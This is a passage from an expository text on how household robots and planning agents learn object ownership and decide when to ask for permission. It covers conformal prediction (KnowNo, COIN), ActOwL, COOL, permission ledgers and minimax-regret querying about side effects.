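Suppose a designer wants the set to contain an object's true owner 80 percent of the time. The steps below again use invented numbers.

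1. *Collect calibration cases.* The designer takes nine objects whose owners are known and records the score that the model gave to the true owner of each: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.12.
2. *Find the threshold.* With nine cases and a new object, there are ten scores in all. If the new object comes from the same source as the others, its true owner's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. There is thus an 80 percent chance that it is at least as high as the eighth-highest calibration score, which is 0.30.
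3. *Form the candidate set.* For a new mug, the model gives the mother 0.50, the father 0.35, the daughter 0.10 and "someone else" 0.05. Only the mother and the father reach 0.30.
4. *Ask or proceed.* Two candidates remain, so the robot asks which of them owns the mug.

An 80 percent target allows some errors, as the father's borrowed laptop shows. Suppose the model gives him a score of 0.83 and "someone else" 0.14. Only the father passes the threshold, so the robot doesn't ask and wrongly treats the laptop as his. With a 90 percent target, the threshold would have been the ninth score, 0.12, so "someone else" would have stayed in the set and the robot would have asked. A higher target prevents more mistakes but leads to more questions.

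The 80 percent target applies to all objects taken together, so a robot could meet it while being right about nearly every mug and wrong about most borrowed laptops. The method also ignores the stakes, because it sets the same target for a mug as for a drawing the robot is about to throw away. A designer could calibrate separately for acts that the robot can't undo and set a much higher target for them. Even when the robot has identified the right owner, it may still need that person's permission.

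Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, were the first to use this method to decide when a robot should ask. Their planner, KnowNo, described in *Robots That Ask For Help*, chooses between actions instead of owners. If someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one, a language model lists possible next steps and scores them. KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", keeps the options that score above a threshold, and asks the person to choose unless exactly one remains. Most of the calibration sets had 400 examples.

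In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner could see. KnowNo completed 74 percent of the tasks, close to its target of 75 percent, but would have completed only 38 percent without help. It needed help in 92 percent of the trials, usually more than once. A simpler method that planned equally well needed help in every trial. Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, KnowNo reduced human help by 10 to 24 percent compared with the alternatives.

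The guarantee still holds with a worse language model. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last options on the list, KnowNo still reached its target of 85 percent. To do so, it asked in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain the task before it scores the options. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024), a team of robots first replans in a different order, and an uncertain robot asks a person only if that fails. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) consults a second language model, keeps only the options in both models' sets, and asks a person if several are left. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the model itself to produce smaller sets of options.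 COIN, a household robot system, uses conformal prediction for ownership.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address a different weakness of KnowNo, its assumption that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. Their robot adds "none of the above" to its options for cases in which every movement it has considered would fail. If that is the only option left in the set, the robot asks a person to show it how to do the task. If several workable options remain, it asks which one the person meant.

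### When the next home has different norms

The guarantee depends on the second step of the calculation, in which the new object's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This is true only if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. That assumption fails if the designer calibrates the robot in one group of homes and sells it to families with different ownership norms.

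Suppose a designer calibrated an agent on Americans' answers to Espinoza's story about the sleeping man and his machete, and the agent's candidate set contained only the sleeper. The agent would meet an 80 percent target in the United States but fall far short of it in the Achuar village, where most people leaned towards the builder.

The agent would also get no warning that the norm is different. The plot and the machete look the same in both places, so the model gives the same scores, the set still contains one name, and the agent asks no more often than before, even though the correct answer has changed. A dark or unfamiliar room may at least lower a robot's scores and lead it to ask for help, but a robot using the wrong norm can remain confident.

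In other robotics work, Rahaman (2026) writes in *When Environments Shift* that conformal guarantees "collapse" when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, lists changes in the surroundings and in operators' behaviour among the reasons a guarantee may not strictly hold after deployment.

Rahaman measures what has changed, such as traffic density, and generates artificial calibration data to match. This method works less well for ownership norms because a robot cannot directly measure whether a family treats presents as loans.

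The robot could instead calibrate in the home where it will work, and Ren and colleagues suggest that it might gather examples with its user there. Labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks, and a family doing the same would have to answer 400 questions before the robot started work. Fewer examples are enough for a modest target, as the nine objects show, but a 97.5 percent target needs at least 39. The family's norms may also change, for example when a grandparent moves in.

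KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person it asks for help chooses correctly. A father who confidently gives the wrong answer can therefore lower the success rate even when the candidate set includes the right answer.

### Whose loss counts

The most serious objection to the value-of-information rule is that it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Horvitz defined his values from the user's point of view. That suited LookOut, because the same person received the help and suffered the interruptions. But when the robot uses someone else's property, the user gets most of the benefit and the owner suffers most of the loss.

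Suppose the robot needs boards for a fence worth 200 (G) to the user, and losing the boards would cost the neighbour 40 (L). The neighbour is away, and waiting to ask would cost 50. Asking is never best here, because its cost exceeds GL/(G + L), which is about 33. The robot should therefore take the boards whenever the chance of an objection is below 83 percent. At 80 percent, taking them is worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 40 = 8, while leaving them is worth 0.

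Even this calculation favours the neighbour, because it assumes that the user gains nothing if the neighbour objects. The user gets a fence either way. If the robot counts that benefit, taking the boards is worth 200 − 40p, which is positive even when the neighbour is certain to object.

A defender of the rule can reply that the designer should give an outsider's loss more weight. If the neighbour's loss counts ten times as much, L is 400, and in the original calculation the robot should ask when the chance of an objection is between 12.5 and 75 percent. Below 12.5 percent it still takes the boards without asking. A larger weight lowers that figure, but a more valuable fence or a longer wait can still make taking the boards without asking the better choice. Someone also has to choose the weight. LookOut let its users set the values, which was reasonable for their own calendars, but a fence-building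 robot with the same setting would let the user decide how much the neighbour's loss counts.

### Authorization as a constraint

In another design, the agent rules out unauthorized acts before it compares the value of its options. *Proactive Service Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, sets out a formal version. The agent keeps a permission ledger that records which acts people have authorized, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as someone giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger. The agent may estimate that an owner would probably agree, but it can't record that estimate as permission.

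At each step the agent can stay silent, ask, assist (for example, by making a suggestion) or act. It first discards any option that the ledger doesn't permit or that has too high a chance of severe harm, then picks the most valuable one left. When it doesn't know whether it has authorization, it may ask for it but not act. The robot that needs boards can't take the neighbour's, however much the user wants a fence. It can wait for the neighbour to return or suggest buying other boards.

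This changes when a question is worth asking. In the drawing example, the robot can no longer throw the drawing away unasked, so the lower threshold of 0.025 disappears. It should ask whenever the chance of an objection is below 0.8, even if the daughter is almost certain to agree. Under the basic rule, an answer is valuable only for what the robot learns, but here a yes also permits an act that was forbidden. Tang and colleagues include this change in the ledger when they calculate what a question is worth.

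The constraint makes the agent ask more often. With a 1 percent chance of an objection, acting is worth 4.55 and asking is worth 3.95, so the constraint loses 0.6 each time. That is a small loss when it protects a drawing that nobody can recover. It is harder to justify for a hundred mugs, unless one answer can cover them all.

The survey presents this as a framework for analysing agents, not as a built and tested system, and two difficulties from earlier remain. First, the designer has to decide which acts need authorization. A robot that needed permission to push in a chair could hardly work, but exempting chairs assumes a norm about them. Second, the ledger is only as good as the process that verifies consent. If that process accepts the father's consent to discard the daughter's drawing, the robot will treat the act as authorized and put the drawing in the bin.

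## Household robots that ask whose things are whose

Since 2019, a few robotics groups have built robots that learn who owns the objects around them. One robot learns from people's objections, two later systems ask questions, and a 2026 system only watches. Their results show how much an agent can learn about ownership by asking, and how many questions it needs.

### Learning from "that's mine"

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, described the Yale robot that stops when a researcher claims the block it is reaching for. For each object, the robot stores the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities can add up to more than one because two people may own a thing together. The robot also has rules written in predicate logic, a notation for stating conditions on things and their relations. The rule "forbid trash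 if ownedBy any" forbids it to throw away anything that somebody owns. A separate list records what the robot may and may not do with particular objects, which allows for exceptions such as a favourite pencil it must not touch. The robot may do anything that neither the rules nor the list forbids.

A rule's strength equals the robot's confidence that the rule's condition is met. If the robot is 75 percent sure that Alexis owns a wallet, the rule against discarding owned things has a strength of 0.75. The robot leaves the wallet alone only if that strength is above a threshold the user sets, so with a threshold of 0.8 it would throw the wallet away.

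When someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot learns who owns the mug, that it may not pick the mug up, and why. Often a person objects without naming an owner. The robot then applies Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot is about to throw away a sheet of paper, and its only rule is not to discard things that someone owns. It gives the daughter a 0.3 chance of owning the paper, the father 0.2 and the mother 0.1. If it treats these chances as independent, the probability that the rule protects the paper is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496. When the mother says "Don't throw that away", the daughter's probability rises to 0.3/0.496, or about 0.60, the father's to 0.40 and the mother's to 0.20. The robot now has good evidence that somebody owns the paper, but it is still unsure who.

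An objection can also mean that the robot is missing a norm. Perhaps nobody owns the paper, but the family keeps anything with writing on it. Tan and colleagues had no principled way to weigh these two explanations, so they used a rule of thumb. The robot looks for a new rule only if more than 10 percent of the permissions it has received conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership. After 30 permissions that fit its rules, the robot could therefore misread the first three objections based on an unfamiliar custom as evidence about who owns what.

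The researchers tested the system in simulation with 20 blocks. Three people owned five each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to throw away every block except those protected by rules it didn't know, and it was corrected after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed.

In a demonstration with a real robot, a researcher stopped it from throwing away a red object by saying that the object was his. The robot correctly guessed that the other red objects were also his and left them alone. When a second researcher told it to throw one of them away, it refused. The second researcher then claimed that the object was his alone, and the robot threw it away. The robot could not check the claim, so it would also have accepted a false one.

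### Choosing the most informative question

ActOwL (Active Ownership Learning) has a robot ask about ownership beforehand, whereas a robot that learns from objections needs someone to be watching when it makes a mistake. Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues introduced ActOwL in 2025 in *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects*, and a journal version followed in 2026.

The robot starts with a map of the objects, a description of their colour, size and shape, and a list of people who might own them. A language model sorts each kind of object into "owned" or "shared" based on its name, and the robot asks only about the owned ones. A probabilistic model then links ownership to place and appearance, on the assumption that one person's belongings tend to lie close together and look alike. So an answer about a red cup also changes the robot's estimate of who owns the red bag beside it.

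ActOwL chooses a question by calculating the question's *information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about who owns what. It keeps 100 versions of its model, each with a different possible assignment of owners and a weight based on how well that version fits the evidence. For each object, it simulates answers and compares the probabilities that the versions assign to them. A question has a high information gain when the versions predict different answers.

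A case with two equally weighted versions shows the calculation. One version says that the things on a desk are probably the father's, and the other says they are probably the mother's. Asked about the cup on the desk, they predict these answers:

| | "The father's" | "The mother's" |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Version B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The information gain is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. If the answer is "the father's", the weight of version A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the robot becomes more confident that he also owns the rest of the desk. If both versions give each parent an even chance of owning an umbrella in the hall, asking about it has an information gain of zero, because neither answer would favour one version over the other.

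Information gain, unlike the value of information, does not depend on what the robot will do with the answer. A question about a cup that nobody wants moved can score higher than one about a drawing the robot is about to put in the paper bin. Using information gain is reasonable for a robot that is learning about a house before anyone gives it a task. But ActOwL does not weigh the gain against how much a question disrupts people, and it keeps asking until it has identified the owner of every object on its list.

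The language model only phrases the question and interprets the reply. If someone answers "It's mine", the robot also has to identify the speaker. The project page by Hashimoto and colleagues describes a step that does this using a detected face and the direction of the voice.

### The boxes that ActOwL never asked about

Hashimoto and colleagues tested ActOwL in three settings. They scored how closely its grouping of objects by owner matched the correct grouping, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. They compared ActOwL with a language model alone and with versions of ActOwL that asked questions in random order, asked the least informative question first, or skipped the language model's sorting.

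The first test used a simulated home with 12 objects and three people. Each person's things had the same colour and lay close together, which suited ActOwL's assumptions. ActOwL scored highest throughout and usually finished within nine questions. The version without sorting needed more questions to match it, and the language model alone improved little as it asked more questions.

The second test had 20 objects, and some of the colours were misleading. This time the version without sorting did better. The language model had classified boxes as shared, although those in this home belonged to individuals. ActOwL recorded that classification as if a user had said it, so it never asked about the boxes.

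Better question selection would not have prevented this, because information gain only ranks the objects still on the list. The robot had treated its guess about how to classify the boxes as settled. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the sorting step should take uncertainty into account.

The mistake is also about a norm. To sort objects, the language model has to decide whether people here share their boxes, for example, and it does so without asking anyone. Its instructions already suggest some answers. For the simulated homes, they describe a family household and give an example in which books and pens have owners but desks and windows do not. For a laboratory, the researchers changed the instructions to explain that each student has a desk, and the model then classified desks as owned. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that such classifications vary with culture and setting.

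One fix would be for the robot to ask about each kind of object that the model labels as shared. In the laboratory these were clocks, dining tables, printers, potted plants, refrigerators and bins, so six questions, one about the rule for each kind, would have covered them. This would catch the mistake of labelling all boxes as shared, but it would work less well in a household with one shared toolbox and two private boxes.

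The third test took place in that laboratory, at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, with a real robot, seven users and 48 objects. Many of the belongings looked alike, so the researchers gave appearance only a tenth of its usual weight. ActOwL did at least as well as the version without sorting and asked fewer questions. But it scored only slightly higher than the version that asked in random order, and it typically took about 40 questions to finish. Choosing questions carefully doesn't help much when appearance is a poor clue to who owns what. The researchers entered the objects' positions and features by hand, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could have gathered them itself.

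ActOwL can record that one person owns a thing or that everyone shares it, but not that only some people share it. For example, it cannot represent a printer that belongs to both parents but not to their daughter.

### More context, but also more questions

The group's next system, COIN, can represent any combination of owners from its list. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) also gave it each person's role and occupation, such as "father, office worker", and a history of who used each object and when. A language model uses this evidence, along with information about nearby and similar objects, to give each person a score between 0 and 1 as a possible owner.

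COIN treats several people as co-owners if all their scores are at least 0.80, within 0.08 of the highest score, and at least 0.20 above everyone else's. For example, if the mother scores 0.92, the father 0.86 and the son 0.30, COIN treats the parents as co-owners.

COIN then uses conformal prediction, with an 80 percent target, to turn the scores into a set of possible owners. It asks about the object with the highest uncertainty, records the answer, and uses it to score the remaining objects again. It stops when its uncertainty about every object is at least as low as in roughly the most certain 5 percent of its calibration cases.

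The researchers tested COIN in one simulated home with three users, 34 objects and seven days of activity. The main measure was subset accuracy, the share of objects for which a system identifies exactly the right set of owners. The results are averages over ten trials.

| Method | Subset accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| COIN | 0.988 | 28.4 |
| COIN without household roles | 0.985 | 33.3 |
| COIN without usage history | 0.988 | 32.5 |
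| COIN without questions | 0.574 | 0 |
| ActOwL | 0.674 | 19.7 |
| Name the most frequent user | 0.647 | 0 |
| Name the most recent user | 0.588 | 0 |

COIN asked about 84 percent of the objects, so it worked out the owners of only five or six by itself. Information about household roles saved about five questions, and usage history saved about four. Without questions, COIN did worse than a rule that names whoever had used the object most, so its high accuracy comes mostly from the answers to its questions. COIN used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and a newer model might guess better.

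Twenty-eight questions may be acceptable if a family has to answer them only once. But if a home had 300 objects and COIN asked about the same share of them, the family would have to answer about 250 questions. A less strict stopping rule would reduce that number, though the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would fall.

COIN asked seemingly unnecessary questions about the sofa and the bed, which the researchers thought it could have recognised as shared. They suggest relying more on common sense to decide what to ask. That would avoid questions about sofas, but ActOwL was relying on the same kind of common sense when it didn't ask about the boxes.

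The simulated usage history was also unusually good evidence of ownership, because the researchers generated it from owners they had already assigned to the objects. A borrowed object still had its owner among its users, and the owners of a shared object used it about equally often. The laptop on the kitchen table fits neither pattern, because the father uses it all week and the colleague who owns it never appears in its history.

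### Does COIN's set contain every owner?

Hashimoto and colleagues state that COIN's set contains all of an object's true owners with at least 80 percent probability, but the guarantee appears to be weaker for objects with several owners.

To calibrate COIN, the researchers calculate an error for each object, equal to 1 minus the highest score among its true owners. They then choose a cutoff q so that a new object's error should be at most q at least 80 percent of the time. The set contains everyone with a score of at least 1 − q, so it includes the highest-scoring true owner whenever the error is at most q. Any other owners may have scored much lower, and the calculation doesn't ensure that they are included.

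Suppose that two parents jointly own every object in a home, and the language model always gives the mother a score of 0.9 and the father a score of 0.4. The error is then always 0.1, so only people with a score of at least 0.9 enter the set. The set always contains the mother and never the father, so it always contains at least one true owner but never all of them.

Using the lowest score among the true owners would fix this. The error would be 0.6, the required score would fall to 0.4, and both parents would be in the set. But a lower requirement can also add non-owners to the set. If the son often scored 0.45, he would be in the set too.

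The two versions of the guarantee differ only for shared objects, and the difference matters most when the robot needs every owner's agreement. If the set included only one of the three sisters who inherited the piano, the robot could sell it without asking the other two.

The experiment was unlikely to reveal this problem because COIN asked about most of the objects in the home, and a person's answer can name all the owners. COIN named the owners of every shared object correctly, but the problem would matter more in a version that asked fewer questions.

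COIN may also ask its questions in the wrong order. The paper describes a larger set of possible owners as a sign of greater uncertainty, but COIN chooses the next object to ask about using 1 minus the set's average score. If the mother and father both score 0.95 for a mug, its uncertainty is 0.05. If only the father is in the set for a book, with a score of 0.80, its uncertainty is 0.20, and COIN asks about the book first. That order makes sense if the parents share the mug, but if only one of them owns it, the robot has two equally strong candidates and may need to ask about the mug more than the book.

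### Owners who are not on the list

ActOwL and COIN both choose each object's owner from a fixed list of people. Neither can identify someone from outside the household, such as a colleague of the father or a dinner guest, as the owner, however clear the evidence is.

COIN's questions can offer "someone else" as an option, but COIN can't record who that is. The language model that interprets the reply is instructed to mark every candidate as a non-owner if the user names only a person who isn't on the list. If the father says, "That laptop belongs to a colleague", COIN records that he, his wife and their child don't own it. This is correct, but COIN would record the same thing for something that nobody owns. A robot that combined this record with Tan and colleagues' rule against discarding owned things would have no reason to keep the laptop.

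ActOwL could make a different mistake, recording a guest called Marie as Mary, who lives there. Its language model has instructions to allow for typing errors by choosing the closest match on the list.

The conformal guarantee also assumes that the list of possible owners is complete. If the list has only the three people in the house, no threshold will produce a set that includes the colleague. KnowNo avoids a similar problem when choosing actions by adding an option for anything not listed, but COIN has no such option when it scores owners. Before an agent can decide what to do about an owner it can't identify, it has to be able to record that such an owner may exist.

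### Watching instead of asking

A robot could avoid interrupting people by working out ownership from what they do. Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, built such a system at Kiel University and ran it on a four-legged Spot robot. The robot recognises people and objects it has seen before and records who used what, where and when. When someone asks it to find Simba's backpack, a language model uses this record to classify objects as owned by one person, shared by several people, or of unknown ownership. Drinking from a bottle counts as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it or standing near it.

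COOL also chooses which rooms to observe, trying to learn as much as possible, as ActOwL does when it chooses questions. It stays where it predicts people will use things, and otherwise moves to rooms that change often or that it hasn't seen for a while.

COOL answered all five ownership questions correctly in a simulated office, but its record of events there contained no errors. A harder test used three hours of sitcom footage in which people passed objects around and changed clothes. COOL answered 84 percent of 30 questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent when the researchers deleted 80 percent of its observations.

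The team also tried the robot in a real office with ten people and 20 objects. In each of four tasks that depended on ownership, it reached the right object in at least nine of ten runs. These results can't be compared directly with COIN's, because COIN had to find the owners of all 34 objects in a home, including shared ones.

Watching also intrudes on the privacy of the people in the room. COOL stores long-term records of where they were and what they handled, in a form that can identify them again. Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone they observed and recommend limits on what such robots keep. A family could agree to be recorded, but a dinner guest might not know that the robot is keeping records.

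COOL also relies on its own norm that a thing probably belongs to whoever regularly uses it. Under this norm, the grandmother's tablet probably belongs to the nine-year-old who plays with it every day. The grandmother paid for it, but the robot didn't see her buy it, and more weeks of watching would only make the robot more confident that the tablet is the boy's. The same is true of the father and the borrowed laptop.

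Huber and colleagues accept that their robot may need to ask when the evidence is sparse or ambiguous, for example because someone has borrowed an object. The robot could watch first and ask only about objects it labels "unknown". It would then ask fewer questions, but this would not help with the laptop, because the robot would be confident that it belongs to the father.

### Knowing the owner is not permission

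ActOwL, COIN and COOL use ownership mainly to work out which object a person means. If the mother says "Bring me my cup", the robot has to pick hers out of several. A mistake is easy to correct, because she can send the robot back for the right one.

Even if the robot knew who owned all four things on the table, it would still have to ask permission or ask what the rule is before throwing the drawing away, and these systems do neither. Tan and colleagues' robot learns what it may do with owned things, but from corrections and instructions rather than by asking. They left borrowing and conflicts between norms for later work.

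The tests also require every object to have a correct owner, whom the researchers know in advance. Tan and colleagues assigned the blocks, Hashimoto and colleagues labelled the objects in the simulated homes, and Huber and colleagues decided who owned what in the sitcom. Fixed answers let researchers calculate an accuracy score, but they exclude cases where people agree on the facts and disagree about the norm. A researcher could include the tablet in such a test only after deciding whether it belonged to the grandmother, the boy or his parents.

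A more realistic test would involve asking each member of a real family separately who owns each object, then comparing their answers. If family members disagreed, ActOwL and COIN would record the view of whichever person they happened to ask, without checking with a second person.

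## Planning with only the changes that have been permitted

A robot can keep a ledger of the changes it is permitted to make, as Tang and colleagues describe, instead of working out who owns everything in a room. It changes nothing unless someone has given it permission, and it asks for more permissions only when its plan needs them. Tan and colleagues' robot, by contrast, could do anything its rules did not forbid. Without a rule about drawings, it could throw the daughter's drawing away, while a robot that needs permission would leave it on the table.

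Under this default, the robot may get nothing done or ask about every object it might touch. Planning researchers have tried to avoid both problems by calculating which permissions could lead to a better plan.

### Free, locked and unknown features

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the robot's task as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model for making decisions in sequence. The model lists the possible states of the world, the actions the robot can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the robot got there. A plan specifies an action for every state the robot might reach, and the best plan has the highest expected total reward.

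Each state is a list of features, such as the robot's location, whether a door is open and whether the carpet is clean. The robot sorts these features into three groups:

- *Free* features are those it knows it may change.
- *Locked* features are those it knows it must not change.
- *Unknown* features are those nobody has told it about.

The robot treats unknown features as locked when it plans. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times a plan takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if the model discounts the future, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The robot maximises the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), but x(s, a) must be zero, however large the reward, for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

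In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and would make it dirty. The robot could instead go through an open door, push one of two boxes aside and open a second door, or it could go around the boxes and open that door. The user knows whether the boxes contain anything fragile, but the robot doesn't. The task implies that the robot may move around and change the switch, but the robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, boxes or doors.

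### Which permissions could matter

There are also a third box and a third door, but the robot has no reason to ask about them because no good plan would touch them. To find the features that do matter, the algorithm imagines different sets of refusals and works out the best plan for each:

1. With nothing locked, the best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. With the carpet locked, the best plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both are relevant.
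3. With the carpet and box 1 locked, the best plan moves box 2 and opens door 2, which adds box 2.
4. With the carpet and both boxes locked, the robot walks around the boxes and opens door 2.
5. With the carpet and door 2 locked, no plan reaches the switch.

Each of the four relevant features could be free or locked, which makes 16 combinations. The algorithm solves only five of them and skips the other 11, because those can't produce a new plan. For instance, locking box 2 alone doesn't change the plan of a robot that would cross the carpet anyway.

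This saving depends on the layout. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each additional relevant feature.

### Choosing questions by worst-case regret

Four questions may still be too many. Zhang and colleagues let the robot interrupt the user once to ask at most k questions, and they try to find the set that minimizes how much the robot could lose by asking the wrong ones. They assume the robot already has a safe plan and is looking for a better one.

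The example below gives the robot such a plan, a long way round that changes nothing. The times are invented.

| Route | What it changes | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 14 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2 and door 2 | 16 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 20 |
| The long way round | Nothing | 30 |

If the robot may ask about two features, it has six pairs to choose from. For each pair, it works out which answers would make it lose the most time compared with choosing another pair. That lost time is the *regret*. Suppose it asks about the carpet and door 2, and the user refuses the carpet but allows the door. The robot then walks around the boxes in 20 minutes. If the user would also have let it move box 1, a different pair of questions would have led to a 14-minute route, so the regret is 6 minutes.

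| Pair | Worst case for that pair | Robot takes | It could have taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door 2 | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Carpet and either box | Only box 1 and door 2 are free | 30 | 14 | 16 |
| Any pair without the carpet | Only the carpet is free | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and door 2, because this pair has the smallest worst-case regret, which makes it the *minimax-regret* choice. Regan and Boutilier (2009) used the same criterion in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* to choose which questions to ask about a user's rewards. They preferred it to judging a plan by its worst possible outcome, which they considered too cautious. That simpler test would not distinguish between the six pairs here, because they all have the same worst outcome, in which the user refuses everything and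 the robot takes the long way round.

Unlike the value-of-information rule, minimax regret doesn't require the robot to estimate how likely the user is to say yes. The drawback is that an unlikely case can determine the choice. Even if the user almost never lets anyone walk on the carpet, the robot will still use one of its two questions to ask about it.

### Faster than exhaustive search, better than a shortcut

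Checking every possible batch takes too long when there are many relevant features, but the algorithm, MMRQ-k, can rule out most batches without evaluating them. Suppose there are 20 routes to the switch, each across a different carpet, which gives 190 pairs of carpets. If the algorithm starts with the carpets on the two best routes, the worst case involves the third-best route. It then has to consider only the pairs among those three carpets.

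Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets in random places. The robot preferred carpets to bare floor, and it always had a safe route that avoided them. MMRQ-k and exhaustive search both found the minimax-regret batch of questions every time. MMRQ-k was much faster, though the paper shows the difference only as curves, without an overall figure. Exhaustive search became so slow with larger batches that they plotted its time only for one, two and three questions.

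The best existing shortcut was a greedy method called Chain of Adversaries. It finds the route whose loss would cause the most regret, adds the features on that route to the batch, and repeats until the batch is full. This can produce a poor batch. Suppose that crossing carpets 1 and 2 takes 10 minutes, crossing only carpet 1 takes 11, crossing only carpet 3 takes 20, and avoiding all three takes 30. The greedy method asks about carpets 1 and 2. If the user refuses carpet 1 but would have allowed carpet 3, the robot loses 10 minutes. If it asks about carpets 1 and 3 instead, it loses at most one minute. An example in the slides by Zhang and colleagues has the same two worst-case losses, 10 and 1.

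In the experiments, the greedy method was faster than MMRQ-k and often chose equally good questions when the batch was small, but its questions were worse than MMRQ-k's as batches grew. When the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, all the methods did well, including random choice. The gap was largest with four questions and ten relevant carpets. MMRQ-k is therefore most useful when a robot can ask only some of many possible questions.

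### When no plan is known to be safe

Without the long way round, the robot in the switch example has no safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely. To ask as few questions as possible on average, the robot does need an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free.

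Suppose that both routes to a switch go through the same door, after which one crosses carpet A and the other crosses carpet B. The robot keeps two lists:

- *What each plan changes*: {door, A} and {door, B}. No safe plan exists if each of these sets contains a locked feature.
- *What would block every plan*: {door} and {A, B}. A safe plan exists if each of these sets contains a free feature.

Every answer makes progress on one list or the other. A yes can cover blocking sets, and a no can rule out plans. The first of two methods in the paper gives each feature a score, which is the chance of a yes times the share of blocking sets it would cover, plus the chance of a no times the share of plans it would rule out. If the door has a 50 percent chance of being free and each carpet has a 60 percent chance, the scores are:

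- Door: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75
- Either carpet: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.50

The robot asks about the door first and needs 1.7 questions on average. Under a simpler rule, it would find the plan most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. It would then start with a carpet and need 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door is better because the search ends immediately if the answer is no.

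The score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when success is unlikely. If the door is 90 percent likely to be free but each carpet is only 10 percent likely, the first method still begins with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. The second method estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer. It begins with the carpets, because two refusals would end the questioning, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

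In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues found that both methods needed close to the fewest questions possible, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, calculating the exact best order took about 41 seconds per question. With 40 carpets, they could no longer calculate it, but the second method still needed fewer questions than the other methods they tried.

### Learning side effects from corrections and other feedback

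A robot can use more than yes-or-no questions to find out what it may change. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot choose what kind of feedback to request. It can ask a person to approve an action, say which of two actions is safer, demonstrate a safe action, or watch and correct it when needed. It can also ask to track the person's gaze. The robot considers how much effort each kind of feedback requires, how likely the person is to provide it, and how well the robot has learned from it so far. It focuses its requests on situations where its earlier predictions were wrong.

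In four simulated domains, this method caused about as little harm as the best alternative or even less. The robot learned from corrections with relatively few requests, but this required someone to watch it constantly. The simulated people always answered truthfully and immediately, and the researchers had not yet tested the method on real users.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot begins by assuming that all its actions are safe, and it learns to penalize harmful side effects rather than rule them out. In their navigation task, each move carries a penalty of 1, and driving over grass adds 5. Even a robot that has learned this penalty perfectly will drive over one square of grass if the way around is more than five moves longer. That may be acceptable on the user's own lawn, but if a neighbour has refused permission, the robot should stay off the grass however long the detour is.

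### Software agents that can see which permissions they need

Recent research has applied permission-based planning to software agents. *Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. But a job can often be done in several ways, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that removing the permissions a chosen plan doesn't use is different from choosing a plan that needs fewer. Zhang and colleagues' robot compares plans only by speed, so once the user has agreed to both the carpet and the door, it will dirty the carpet to save a minute.

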